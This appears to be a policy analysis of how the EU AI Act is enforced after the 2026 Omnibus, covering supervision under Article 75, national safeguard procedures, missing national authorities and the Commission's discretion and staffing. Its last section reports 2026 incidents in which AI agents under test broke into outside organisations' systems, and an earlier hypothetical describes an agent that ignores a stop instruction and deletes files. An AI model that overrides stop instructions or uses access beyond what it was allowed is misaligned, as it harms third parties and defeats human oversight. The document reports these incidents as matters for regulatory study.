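Article 75 sets out who supervises a product built on a general-purpose AI model. The 2024 version gave the AI Office powers over an AI system when the same provider had developed both the system and the model. Those powers weren't exclusive, so a national authority could have claimed the same case. That version never took effect, because the Omnibus replaced its main paragraph a few days before Article 75 began to apply. The AI Office's exclusive competence and its new enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

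The table applies the two versions to the company that provides each system.

| AI system | Supervisor under the 2024 text | Supervisor since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot from the model's own developer | AI Office, perhaps alongside national authorities | AI Office alone |
| Chatbot from a sister company of the model's developer | National authority | AI Office alone |
| Start-up's chatbot on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
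| Assistant built into a very large online platform | National authority, unless the same company made the assistant and its model | AI Office alone |
| Software for a medical device, from the model's developer | AI Office, perhaps alongside national authorities | National authority |
| Safety software for a power grid, from the model's developer | AI Office, perhaps alongside national authorities | National authority |

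The amendment in the second row closes a loophole. A corporate group could have put its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another, then argued that they had different providers. The amended text in the EU's Omnibus covers all providers in the same "undertaking", the usual term in EU competition law for a single business, however many companies it consists of.

The last two rows come from a list of exceptions for systems that already have a specialised supervisor. The list covers systems related to products under the Union's product safety laws, safety systems for critical infrastructure, systems for the administration of justice, and systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide themselves. The last exception is narrow because Article 75 applies to such a body only if it also developed the underlying model or belongs to the same undertaking as the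 developer, and few banks train their own general-purpose models. The exceptions apply only to the rule about same-provider systems, so the AI Office supervises a system built into a very large platform whatever its purpose.

One product can still have two supervisors, because the AI Office's exclusive power covers the provider but covers a deployer (an organisation that uses the system) only if it belongs to the same undertaking. If a Danish employer uses a model developer's chatbot to rank job applicants, the AI Office supervises the developer and the Danish authorities supervise the employer. The AI Office and the Danish authorities may each need records that the other can demand more easily.

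The Omnibus also gave the AI Office stronger powers over systems than it has over models. In a case about a chatbot, its officials can enter a company's premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The AI Office can also order the company to keep data and impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. Articles 91 to 93, which govern models, include no power to enter premises. If a company makes both the chatbot and the model, the AI Office may therefore do better to start with the chatbot. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can use the evidence it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the Act also contains the rules on models, so it could probably use the same evidence in a case about the model.

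Under the Omnibus's preamble, authorities may use information obtained under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. The Commission enforces both laws against the largest platforms, so without that agreement, the AI Office could have to request documents about a dangerous assistant on X that other Commission officials already hold.

### Arguments over the shift

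The preamble justifies the wider exclusive power on the grounds of coherence with the Commission's authority over models and the "reach and impacts" of the systems concerned. The power also has a practical advantage, because developers often change the model when they update a chatbot. Two supervisors would have to agree on which change caused a fault, and the one in charge of the chatbot couldn't demand the model's test results. A single supervisor avoids that dispute, which helps in handling a warning about loss of control.

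Member States could object to the Omnibus while it was still a draft, and a European Union compilation contains comments from 21 governments on a compromise text, due by 26 February 2026. The case for national supervision is strongest in sectors that national regulators already know. An energy regulator, for example, knows what happens if an operator suddenly switches off a control system, while the AI Office would have to ask. The final text leaves most of these sectors to national regulators.

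The objection that the AI Office is too far from local harms is harder to answer. A Finnish teenager's parents may notice that a chatbot encourages self-harm in Finnish before anyone in Brussels does, but the Finnish authority can't order the provider to act. It can only send the AI Office a request and wait up to four months for a reply. The amended Article 75 contains no exception for emergencies. The AI Office can decide to act sooner or to ask a national authority to investigate on its behalf, but it doesn't have to do either.

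The shift also raises a question of independence. Union law protects data protection authorities from political instructions, while the AI Office belongs to the Commission, which also pursues industrial and trade policies. The AI Act normally has data protection authorities, or bodies with similar guarantees of independence, supervise high-risk AI in policing, migration and justice. If a model developer sells a migration office a tool for assessing asylum claims, the AI Office now supervises the developer, while the independent authority supervises the migration office. Data protection authorities still have their powers under the General Data Protection Regulation, so if a chatbot leaks personal data, they can act against its provider without waiting for the AI Office.

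### Requests between the two levels

The Omnibus left the other paragraphs of the original Article 75 in place, and two of them involve the AI Office in national cases. Under the first, national authorities must cooperate with the AI Office on compliance checks when a general-purpose system may break the rules and customers can use it directly for at least one high-risk purpose. They must also inform the AI Board and their counterparts in other countries.

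Under the second, a national authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The authority must first have made all appropriate efforts to get the information itself. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. That could be tight if the AI Office has to request the documents from the developer, but the deadline is firm, and the authority would have no such deadline if it asked the Commission to use its powers over the model.

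Both paragraphs depend on the high-risk classification, which doesn't apply until 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Until then an authority can ask for information, but a developer or the AI Office could answer that no product is yet legally high-risk. The delay also affects joint investigations, which national authorities can propose to the Commission, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The Act provides for these mainly where high-risk systems pose a serious risk in several countries.

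The scientific panel can help sooner, because Article 14 of the European Commission's regulation on the panel covers any market surveillance work under the Act. The AI Office has its usual two weeks to accept or refuse a national authority's request, and it must consider how busy the panel is and whether every country has fair access to the experts. If it accepts, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors, so twenty requests at once would occupy all 60 members if nobody served twice. The regulation sets no deadline for the experts' work. The authority's government may have to pay the experts' fees, which the Omnibus aligned with the Commission's own rates.

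If three panel members examine a product at a national authority's request and conclude that the model is at fault, they have grounds to propose a qualified alert to their colleagues, subject to the confidentiality rules. A small country's request could therefore lead to a warning about the model without the national authority having to prove anything about it.

When the AI Office handles a system, it must also keep national authorities informed. It must send a copy of any request for information to the authority of the country where the company or its legal representative is based, and inform that authority before an inspection. Before it restricts or withdraws a system, it must notify the authority of each country whose market is affected. Authorities in countries where people were harmed but the company has no office may therefore learn of the case only when the AI Office is ready to restrict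 or withdraw the system.

### National bans and the Union safeguard procedure

When a national authority has enough reason to think that an AI system under its supervision endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 requires it to evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system doesn't comply, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. The company has to correct every copy it has made available in the Union, so an order from one country can protect users in every member state.

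If the company doesn't comply, the authority can provisionally ban or restrict the system on its national market, and must notify the Commission and the other Member States, which then have three months to object. If none of them objects, the law treats the measure as justified, and every Member State must restrict the system on its market without undue delay.

An objection starts the Union safeguard procedure in Article 81. The Commission can also start the procedure itself if it thinks the ban breaks Union law. It consults the authority and the company and must decide within six months of the original notification whether the ban was justified. If it was, all Member States must take similar measures; otherwise, the country that imposed the ban must lift it.

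| Stage | Ordinary breach | Prohibited AI practice |
|---|---|---|
| Company corrects the system | Up to 15 working days | Up to 15 working days |
| Other countries and the Commission may object | 3 months from notification | 30 days from notification |
| Commission decides, if there is an objection | 6 months from notification | 60 days from notification |

Once a national authority has finished its evaluation, an uncontested ban can take almost four months to reach the whole Union, and a contested one almost seven. The ban in the authority's own country can take effect as soon as the company misses its deadline. The wait protects companies from a single regulator's mistake and is tolerable when the danger is mostly in one country, but it is poorly suited to an AI agent that anyone can use over the internet.

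A bigger weakness in the near future is that the procedure leads to an order only if the system breaks the Act, and few of the Act's rules apply to an ordinary chatbot. A chatbot that involves no prohibited practice and tells people they are talking to a machine may comply with the Act and still be dangerous. Article 82 lets authorities act against compliant systems, but only high-risk ones.

An authority could rely instead on Article 16 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which allows measures against products that are liable to endanger users' health or safety. The company might answer that the AI Act's more specific rules leave no room for this. The authority probably has the better case, because Article 74 of the AI Act applies the Market Surveillance Regulation to AI systems generally, and it would be odd if a law meant to make AI safer removed a power that authorities have over other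 products. But a court would have to settle the question, and a cautious authority might hesitate to act.

### Countries without an authority

Only seven Member States had designated an authority a month after the August 2025 deadline, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025). In November 2026, the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *Ευρώπη* (2026) that 16 of the 27 had still not completed the designation. Six of them (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia) had chosen no authority, and the other ten had made provisional decisions that still needed formal adoption. The Commission confirmed the figures, as the Armenian site mitk.am also reports.

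The Future of Life Institute counted slightly differently in June 2026, finding nine countries with both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, twelve with partial arrangements and six with none. The six included Estonia and Greece, which had apparently made some progress by November. The institute listed Hungary as complete because a government decree had appointed the Minister for Enterprise Development. Hungary may have changed its arrangements since, or the Commission may not have accepted them. The Commission's confirmation deserves more weight because it is more recent and comes from the body that receives the notifications.

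A provisional decision can mean different things in different countries. Spain set up a specialised AI agency in 2023, but the Commission still listed its designation as pending in spring 2026. Germany's government had chosen its Federal Network Agency but needed parliament to pass the law. Such bodies can answer questions and study products, but a company might challenge a fine or ban imposed before the authority's powers were in force.

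A missing national authority causes problems beyond unanswered complaints. Under the Omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority. All 27 countries have named these bodies, but in six countries they have no national authority to ask. If a company obstructs an AI Office inspection, the national authority must assist, with the police if necessary. In Belgium, the AI Office couldn't yet call on a designated AI authority for this.

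Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to open formal proceedings against the countries that had missed the deadline. The Commission can do so, and the threat might hurry a reluctant government. But the proceedings often take years, so they are unlikely to help anyone with a warning to report this winter.

### Ireland's divided supervision

A country with many authorities still has to decide which one takes a case. *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, from the Blavatnik School of Government, reports that France plans to involve 14 bodies, while Lithuania has a single market surveillance authority and Poland is creating one. Ireland is an example of how a divided model is supposed to work.

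Ireland announced fifteen competent authorities in September 2025. Mondaq's *Ireland Adopts Distributed Model For AI Oversight* lists among them the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission, the Health Products Regulatory Authority, the Commission for Railway Regulation and the Workplace Relations Commission. An Irish law in force since 31 July 2026 added the AI Office of Ireland, which is separate from the European Commission's AI Office. According to Mondaq, the Irish office coordinates the other authorities and is the single point of contact with the EU, but the sector authorities investigate and enforce.

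Suppose an Irish bank's chatbot, built on another company's model, reveals one customer's debts to another. The Central Bank supervises the bank's financial services, and the Data Protection Commission protects the customer's data. An authority that receives a complaint must make an initial assessment of it, then act on the complaint, dismiss it or send it to another authority. The customer doesn't need to know which body is responsible, but each transfer could add another assessment.

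Dividing supervision by sector helps because the Central Bank knows the bank, has inspectors who visit it and can judge whether switching off the chatbot would leave customers stranded. But it makes a fault that crosses sectors harder to recognise. If the same model also misbehaves in a hospital and a recruitment agency, three authorities may each see one minor incident. The Irish office is meant to keep a register that includes serious incidents with high-risk systems. Those entries could reveal the pattern, but they would not cover the two chatbots or many other ordinary products.

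Fines take longer than orders. An officer refers a suspected breach to an independent adjudicator, the authority decides whether to adopt the finding, and the company has 28 days to appeal to the High Court. If the company doesn't appeal, the authority must still ask the court to confirm the finding. Officers can issue a prohibition notice without waiting for this process if they reasonably suspect a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

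### A chatbot on the market in two countries

A hypothetical case shows how these rules fit together. A firm of nine people in Vilnius sells a chemistry tutor to students in Lithuania and Austria. The tutor runs on an American company's systemic-risk model, which it accesses over the internet. A teacher in Kaunas discovers that the tutor gives workable instructions for making a toxic gas if a student phrases the question as homework. A week later, a student in Graz follows such instructions and ends up in hospital.

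The teacher can complain to Lithuania's Communications Regulatory Authority, which supervises the firm. The AI Office doesn't supervise the tutor, because an unrelated company developed the model it runs on. The tutor only answers questions and doesn't grade students or decide on admissions, so it wouldn't be high-risk even after the postponed rules for high-risk systems begin. The authority can inspect the tutor and ask the firm for its records. If the firm has met its transparency duties, though, the authority may have to rely on the Market Surveillance Regulation to order a correction.

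The student's parents have no Austrian market surveillance authority to complain to. The AI Service Desk at Austria's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator supports the introduction of the Act but hasn't received enforcement powers. The police can investigate the injury. Anyone may complain under the Act, so the parents can also write to the Lithuanian authority, but they would first have to work out that the firm is in Vilnius and that the complaint should go there.

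The next step depends on the cause. Suppose the firm deleted the developer's safety instructions because they made the tutor refuse ordinary chemistry questions. The Lithuanian authority asks the firm to restore the instructions. Because the firm does this on its own servers, the fix protects students in both Graz and Kaunas, and Austria's lack of an authority does little harm.

If the firm refuses, the Lithuanian authority can ban the tutor in Lithuania, provided it can establish a legal ground. Under the Article 79 procedure, the ban would extend to Austria after three months without objections, but no Austrian authority would be ready to enforce it. The tutor could stay available in Graz while the Austrian government decided who should act.

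If the model itself gives these instructions in every product that runs on it, the Lithuanian authority can ask the firm to add a filter, but it can't order the American company to change the model. It also can't use the 30-day procedure for information, because the tutor isn't high-risk. It can ask the scientific panel for help, or ask the Commission to use its powers over the model. If the AI Office is persuaded, the developer may be able to correct the model for both countries within days, even though Austria has no authority.

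The case is hardest if the firm is in Graz. The Lithuanian authority could restrict the tutor in Lithuania, but the firm's staff, computers and records would be in Austria, where no counterpart authority could inspect them on its behalf. The AI Office could examine the model but not the firm's set-up. If the firm had caused the fault, Austrian users would depend on the firm acting voluntarily, on the police, or on a product safety regulator willing to interpret its remit as covering software.

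### The national security exclusion

Under Article 2(3), the Act doesn't apply to AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. It also doesn't affect Member States' powers over national security. The exclusion doesn't cover ordinary policing or products sold to both armies and hospitals.

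The Act's military exclusion applies to AI systems, so a model that its developer also sells to civilian customers remains subject to the Commission's powers. Suppose a defence ministry runs an agent on such a model, and the agent ignores an instruction to stop and deletes files on another ministry's network. The Act would not apply to the agent, but the same tendency to ignore instructions may well exist in the civilian products, and the Commission could investigate it there.

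The AI Office might never hear about the incident, because the ministry has no duty under the Act to report it. If the ministry runs the model on its own servers, the developer may not learn of the incident either. A developer that does find out could argue that a system excluded from the Act can't cause a "serious incident" as the Act defines it. The AI Office could reply that the developer must still assess and reduce its model's systemic risks, using everything it knows. The EU treaties also allow a government to withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

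A government could also invoke national security when an AI agent attacks a civilian target, such as a power company. The Act's national security exclusion wouldn't cover an ordinary commercial agent just because the attack threatened the country, so the AI Office could still investigate the model. But an intelligence service might take over the inquiry and classify the traces the agent left. The AI Office would then have to rely on the developer's account of what its model had done.

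## The Commission's discretion, staff and exposure to political pressure

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the Commission "may" use its powers after a qualified alert. The same word appears in Articles 91 to 93, which set out those powers. The Commission can therefore close even a unanimous alert without questioning the provider. That normally ends the matter, because no other body can enforce the model rules against the provider.

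### What the freedom is for

If the Commission had to investigate every alert, a weak one could occupy its few specialists while a more dangerous model went unexamined. Discretion also lets the Commission drop a case once the provider has fixed the fault, or have a quick conversation instead of making a formal demand. The Commission has said that it may use its formal powers where compliance dialogues "are not sufficient", and it expected to intensify those dialogues after August 2026.

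Outsiders can't easily tell whether the Commission is being patient or neglectful. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) argues that providers will take the rules seriously if the first dialogues end in binding commitments, but will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid a confrontation if they end in vague assurances. The Commission has said that it will place more trust in companies that signed the Code of Practice and send more requests to those that didn't. That is a reasonable way to ration staff time, but a warning about a signatory's model may then have to overcome a presumption that the company is behaving well.

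### Challenging a decision not to act

EU law offers several ways to challenge inaction, all of them slow or weak.

| Route | Who can use it | Main conditions | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court action for failure to act | Member States and EU institutions; others only if the missing decision would concern them directly and individually | A written call to act, two months' wait, then two months to sue | The court declares the inaction unlawful and the Commission must comply |
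| Court action to annul a refusal | The same | A decision with legal effects; normally two months to sue | The court annuls the refusal and the Commission must decide again |
| Complaint to the European Ombudsman | EU citizens, residents and organisations based in the Union | Approach the Commission first; complain within two years | A finding of maladministration and a recommendation |
| Parliamentary committee of inquiry | Parliament, if a quarter of its members ask | An alleged breach or maladministration that no court is examining | A public report |
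| Motion of censure | Parliament | Two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members | The whole Commission resigns |

The first route is an action for failure to act under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The main obstacle is that the action can succeed only where the Commission had a duty to act. In 1989 the Court of Justice rejected a case from Star Fruit, a Belgian banana trader that wanted the Commission to take France to court over its import rules. Because the Commission had discretion over whether to start such proceedings, a company could not require it to. The word "may" in the AI Act gives the Commission a similar defence.

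Sweden, by contrast, won its case in 2015, when the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to set scientific criteria for chemicals that disrupt hormones. The law had set a firm deadline, which the Commission missed. The judgment still came about 17 months after Sweden sued.

The closest thing to such a date in the alert procedure is the AI Office's two-week limit. If the Office left a complete alert unanswered for three months, a government could formally call on the Commission to decide, wait two months and then sue. But the Commission could normally end that case by closing the alert, because a refusal is also a decision. The government could try to have the closure annulled, but the court would look only for procedural errors, missing reasons or a manifest mistake, and wouldn't substitute its own view of how dangerous the model was. The government would also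 have to know about the alert, and the AI Office doesn't have to tell the AI Board about alerts it closes.

The scientific panel almost certainly can't sue, because it is an advisory group without legal personality. A start-up that had complained as a downstream provider would have a better argument. In competition law, a company whose complaint the Commission rejects receives a reasoned decision that it can challenge in court. The AI Act lets downstream providers complain but doesn't explicitly give them a right to a reasoned rejection, so judges would have to infer one.

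A hospital could also claim damages if an AI agent attacked its network after the Commission had ignored a warning. The hospital would have to show that the Commission seriously breached a rule meant to protect parties like it, and that the breach caused the loss. A serious breach is harder to prove when the Commission has wider discretion.

The Ombudsman is the most practical route for an individual scientist. A panel member who lives in the Union could complain that the AI Office closed an alert without explanation. Because the complaint concerns good administration, the member wouldn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. The Ombudsman can inspect the Commission's files and recommend that it give reasons, but the Commission can reject the recommendation.

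Parliament has more political influence. Censure is too drastic for a dispute over one model, and no censure motion has ever passed. But members can ask questions, attract publicity and, together with the national governments, set the Commission's budget. The clearest official account of how many people work at the AI Office came in answer to one such question.

### Staff and money

After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. More than 40 of them worked in the AI Safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

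The larger number is a poor measure of enforcement staff because the AI Office's six units, as listed by the European Commission, include ones for robotics, health and innovation policy. Only the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit are central to a warning about a model. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that these two units had 71 people between them at the end of July 2026. Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* gives a lower figure for the unit that evaluates models, perhaps because it counts staff on a different date or defines them differently.

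In May 2024 the Commission planned for the AI Office to employ more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. Two years later the office had about that many, but the AI Omnibus had also made it responsible for many chatbots and other systems.

New staff will arrive slowly. McNeil (2026) wrote at the end of July, in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, that 38 more people would begin monitoring AI companies. The European Commission's official call, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), describes about 40 contract posts spread over 2027. The posts depend on budget negotiations, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment. If every post were filled and nobody left, the two units would have about 111 people. Pour Demain, a think tank cited by Christoph, recommends at least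 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

The number of providers is less certain. In October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent safety questions to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and copyright questions to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that more than 30 received the copyright questions, but that figure may combine both groups.

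On Virkkunen's numbers, the AI Safety unit has about four people for each of the 10 companies. That might be enough to read reports and hold regular meetings, but it would be tight if several warnings arrived together. If a serious evaluation occupied eight specialists for three months, five evaluations at once would take the whole unit, leaving nobody to study new alerts or answer national authorities. The AI Office can hire outside experts, appoint panel members and get help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but its own staff still have to instruct them and judge their findings.

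Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written when the AI Office had about 125 staff, put its budget at 46.5 million euros, compared with 100 million pounds for Britain's AI Security Institute. The two sums may cover different periods, and the AI Office's budget paid for much more than safety tests. In 2025 the Commission also put out a tender worth about 9 million euros for outside help in assessing risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Neither the AI Office's budget nor the tender is a budget for evaluations in 2026, so it's hard to say how many the office could afford.

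Recruitment has also been a problem. Transformer reported that in 2025 the AI Office had attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and the British institute but still lacked a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. It filled the adviser's post in time for enforcement, but applications had closed in December 2024.

### The criticism of autumn 2026

The first prominent complaint about enforcement came from Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat and ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. He told a Politico podcast that the Commission's working methods didn't suit such fast-changing technology and that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises his remarks and a New York Times article based on more than 20 interviews. The newspaper reported that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement and that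 fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. It also reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners hadn't decided whether to regulate more strictly, given the economic and geopolitical disadvantages of doing so alone.

Virkkunen's public statements that autumn amount to the Commission's answer. She said it would keep enforcing its rules and had questioned the leading companies. She told reporters that modern models were becoming harder to assess, so evaluators needed considerable expertise and enough time. The AI Office had therefore sent companies guidance on how outside evaluations should work, TVN24 reports. At an industry summit in Dublin on 14 October, she criticised developers, saying competition had led them to invest too little time and money in testing, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*.

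The Commission can fairly defend its speed. It sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first case against a large platform within months of the main duties taking effect, and none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, as Christoph notes. Four months without a fine under the AI Act is therefore unremarkable.

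The complaint about resources is stronger. Virkkunen argues that evaluation takes time and rare skills, which is also a reason to have more evaluators. The 2027 posts may help, but a warning that arrives in January 2027 will reach a team about the same size as the one Voss criticised.

### Promoting AI, negotiating trade and enforcing the Act

The Commission wants European companies to build and use more AI. Virkkunen has said the most important task is to speed up the development of European models so that the Union doesn't depend on Chinese and American ones. The Commission also negotiates trade for all 27 member states, including with the US government, which opposes international rules on AI. According to Uuk's November newsletter, Brussels is pursuing a global AI agreement and hopes that President Trump's losses in the midterm elections will make one easier to reach.

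These roles could make enforcement more lenient or more severe. The Commission might go easy on an American company to protect a trade deal, or on Mistral because it is one of Europe's few developers of advanced models. It might also be tempted to treat an American competitor harshly, and even a justified restriction could look like protectionism. Companies also lobby, though not all for the same thing. In Dublin, OpenAI's finance chief warned against safety rules that slow developers down too much, while Microsoft's president called for mandatory incident reporting.

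No public evidence shows that trade or industrial policy has changed an enforcement decision about a model under the AI Act. This is only weak evidence that such pressure has had no effect, because the powers are new, the Commission hasn't announced any measure stronger than a request for information, and a decision not to act against a company would leave few traces.

Political pressure seems to have briefly delayed a Commission competition decision in September 2025. The Commission held back a planned fine on Google over its advertising technology, reportedly after the trade commissioner objected while the EU was waiting for the United States to lower tariffs on European cars. It fined Google almost 3 billion euros a few days later. A similar delay would matter more if an AI model were already breaking into networks.

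However, McNeil reports that the Commission fined large technology companies billions of euros in the last week of July 2026, days before its powers over AI models began. It did so even though earlier fines had irritated Trump.

The AI Omnibus is a clearer case of economic policy weakening the Act, since worries about competitiveness helped to delay the high-risk rules. But Parliament and the national governments adopted that delay openly, as legislation, and could have rejected it. They have no vote on whether the Commission investigates a model.

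On 16 November the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers asked it to stay vigilant "in the face of external pressures". Their joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, also recommends that Europe expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies and foreign actors that develop it. The statement gives no example of a decision that such pressure has changed.

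### Proposals for change

An independent agency would separate enforcement from trade and industrial policy. Parliament proposed something similar in its 2023 draft of the AI Act, which made the AI Office an independent body with its own legal personality, though its tasks were mainly coordination. The final law put the AI Office inside the Commission.

An agency with a protected budget and a director whom the Commission couldn't easily dismiss would find it easier to act against a company that mattered to trade talks. The Union recently built one with strong powers, the anti-money-laundering authority. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and it is due to start directly supervising about 40 financial firms in 2028. An AI agency on the same schedule would start supervising companies in the mid-2030s. Moving the AI Office's work to a new agency could also distract the Office's experienced staff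 during the years when it needs them most.

Parliament can force the Commission to resign but would have less direct control over the director of an independent agency. Case law dating from 1958 also limits how much discretion the Union can delegate to an agency, so a new law would have to define closely when the agency could withdraw a model.

A more modest version would follow the approach to medicines, where a European agency assesses the evidence and the Commission takes the final decision. If the AI agency published its assessments, the Commission could overrule its experts only in public. The extra step would take time, so the Commission would need to keep its power to act first in an emergency.

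*A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (2024), by Claudio Novelli, Philipp Hacker and colleagues, suggests merging the advisory bodies, out of concern that their tasks overlap. A single body could give the Commission one opinion, and its members would hear about both technical research and problems in businesses. The merger could shorten consultations, but it wouldn't speed up a decision that is waiting for an evaluator or for a commissioner's approval.

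Combining the scientific panel with the Advisory Forum could also undermine warnings. The panel's members must be independent of AI providers, but the forum includes companies, and one of its two new co-chairs is an executive at Starkdata, a Portuguese AI analytics firm. If company representatives could vote on a qualified alert, a provider could more easily dismiss it as a competitor's attack. A joint secretariat, or regular meetings like those the bodies' chairs held in November, would provide much of the benefit of combining them without changing who votes.

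The second demand in the November 2026 open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government, is that the EU be able to check providers' claims, such as how much computing power they used and what their evaluations found. The Future Society wrote the letter with CeSIA and Pour Demain, and its supporters include two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Uuk reports that they object to the Act's most demanding duties resting on what providers declare about themselves.

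With its own testing team, the AI Office could repeat a test if a company reported that its model had passed one for hacking ability, instead of debating the company's summary. It might also find models that should count as systemic-risk models but whose developers had never notified it. The Commission already has legal powers to demand documents and access, so it could start without a new law. It would have to pay for secure computers and for people who could earn more at the companies they examine. Until the team grew, routine checks would compete with urgent cases for the same specialists.

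The letter also backs an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. Such a board could help governments compare evidence about a model used in many countries, but it would help little if the Commission had already received a warning and chosen not to pursue it.

The Commission could make smaller internal changes sooner. According to Uuk's October newsletter, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface recommends that the AI Office and the team enforcing the Digital Services Act connect their risk assessments. Both now deal with ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated as a very large online search engine. Current limits on reusing companies' information would restrict what the two teams could exchange, but they could still agree on a common way to rank risks.

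One way to check the Commission's discretion would be to require the AI Office to give reasons when it closes an alert, as it must when it declines a national authority's request about a chatbot. The Commission could still decline to act, but panel members, the Ombudsman and possibly a court could examine its reasons. Giving reasons would take some staff time for every alert the AI Office closed.

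## The loss-of-control incidents of 2026 as a test

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of organisations not involved in the tests. The Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel all faced the same warning about loss of control. Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, disclosed one of the break-ins on 16 July. By 25 November, 132 days later, the Commission had sent the two companies two rounds of questions and had announced no stronger action.

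### The incidents

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. On 30 July, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

In September, OpenAI confirmed an earlier case from May, in which its agents got into RubyGems, a site where programmers download shared code. Ruby Central, which runs the site, stopped new registrations for four days from 12 May and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI says its agents used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to collect public information.

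Other developers had similar trouble. On 18 September, Google said that one of its Gemini models had accessed the systems of three real companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). In an October speech, Henna Virkkunen of the Commission also mentioned Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

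### The European response

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the previous step | Days since 16 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | | 0 |
| 31 July | Commission says OpenAI and Anthropic had told it before going public | 15 | 15 |
| 2 August | Commission's powers over models begin | 2 | 17 |
| 24 August | Commission sends its first requests for information, to more than 30 companies | 22 | 39 |
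| 17 September | AI Board discusses the incidents | 24 | 63 |
| 9 October | Scientific panel holds a special meeting | 22 | 85 |
| 6 November | AI Office asks OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves | 28 | 113 |
| 23 November | Scientific panel holds its second regular meeting | 17 | 130 |

According to The Indian Express, Commission officials said at the 31 July briefing that both companies had informed them privately and would send more information. They added that the Commission might follow up more formally. The officials gave no dates, so it's unclear whether the Commission heard about the Hugging Face break-in before or after 16 July.

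Outsiders could not see these contacts. A day before the briefing, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, as calling Europe's response "silence".

The first formal step was a set of information requests to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, 22 days after the powers began. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date fits better, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August.

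The Turkish magazine Ekonomist, citing Politico, reported before the AI Board's 17 September meeting that Commission officials would give the national representatives a technical presentation on the incidents. The Board also planned to discuss international cooperation on advanced models through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The Watcher Post reported that the members did discuss the incidents at the meeting.

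Virkkunen convened the scientific panel on 9 October. According to the European Commission, the members discussed the loss-of-control incidents, how well people can still monitor advanced models, and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build more capable AI. The special meeting took place 85 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, although the panel had existed since 1 June and the Commission could have asked for its view in July.

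### Two rounds of questions

Press reports disagree about when OpenAI and Anthropic received which request. In early September, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported Virkkunen's explanation that the requests had gone to only some providers because the Commission was already in close dialogue with others. OpenAI and Anthropic were known to be in contact with the Commission, so readers could easily have concluded that neither had received a request. But on 9 October, Virkkunen told European news agencies that both companies had received questions (TVN24 and Rhein-Zeitung, 2026).

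Within a week, several outlets treated the requests as a new investigation. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described both companies as under investigation. Punto Informatico wrote that the AI Office had questioned them on the panel's advice. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, wrote that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary explanations insufficient.

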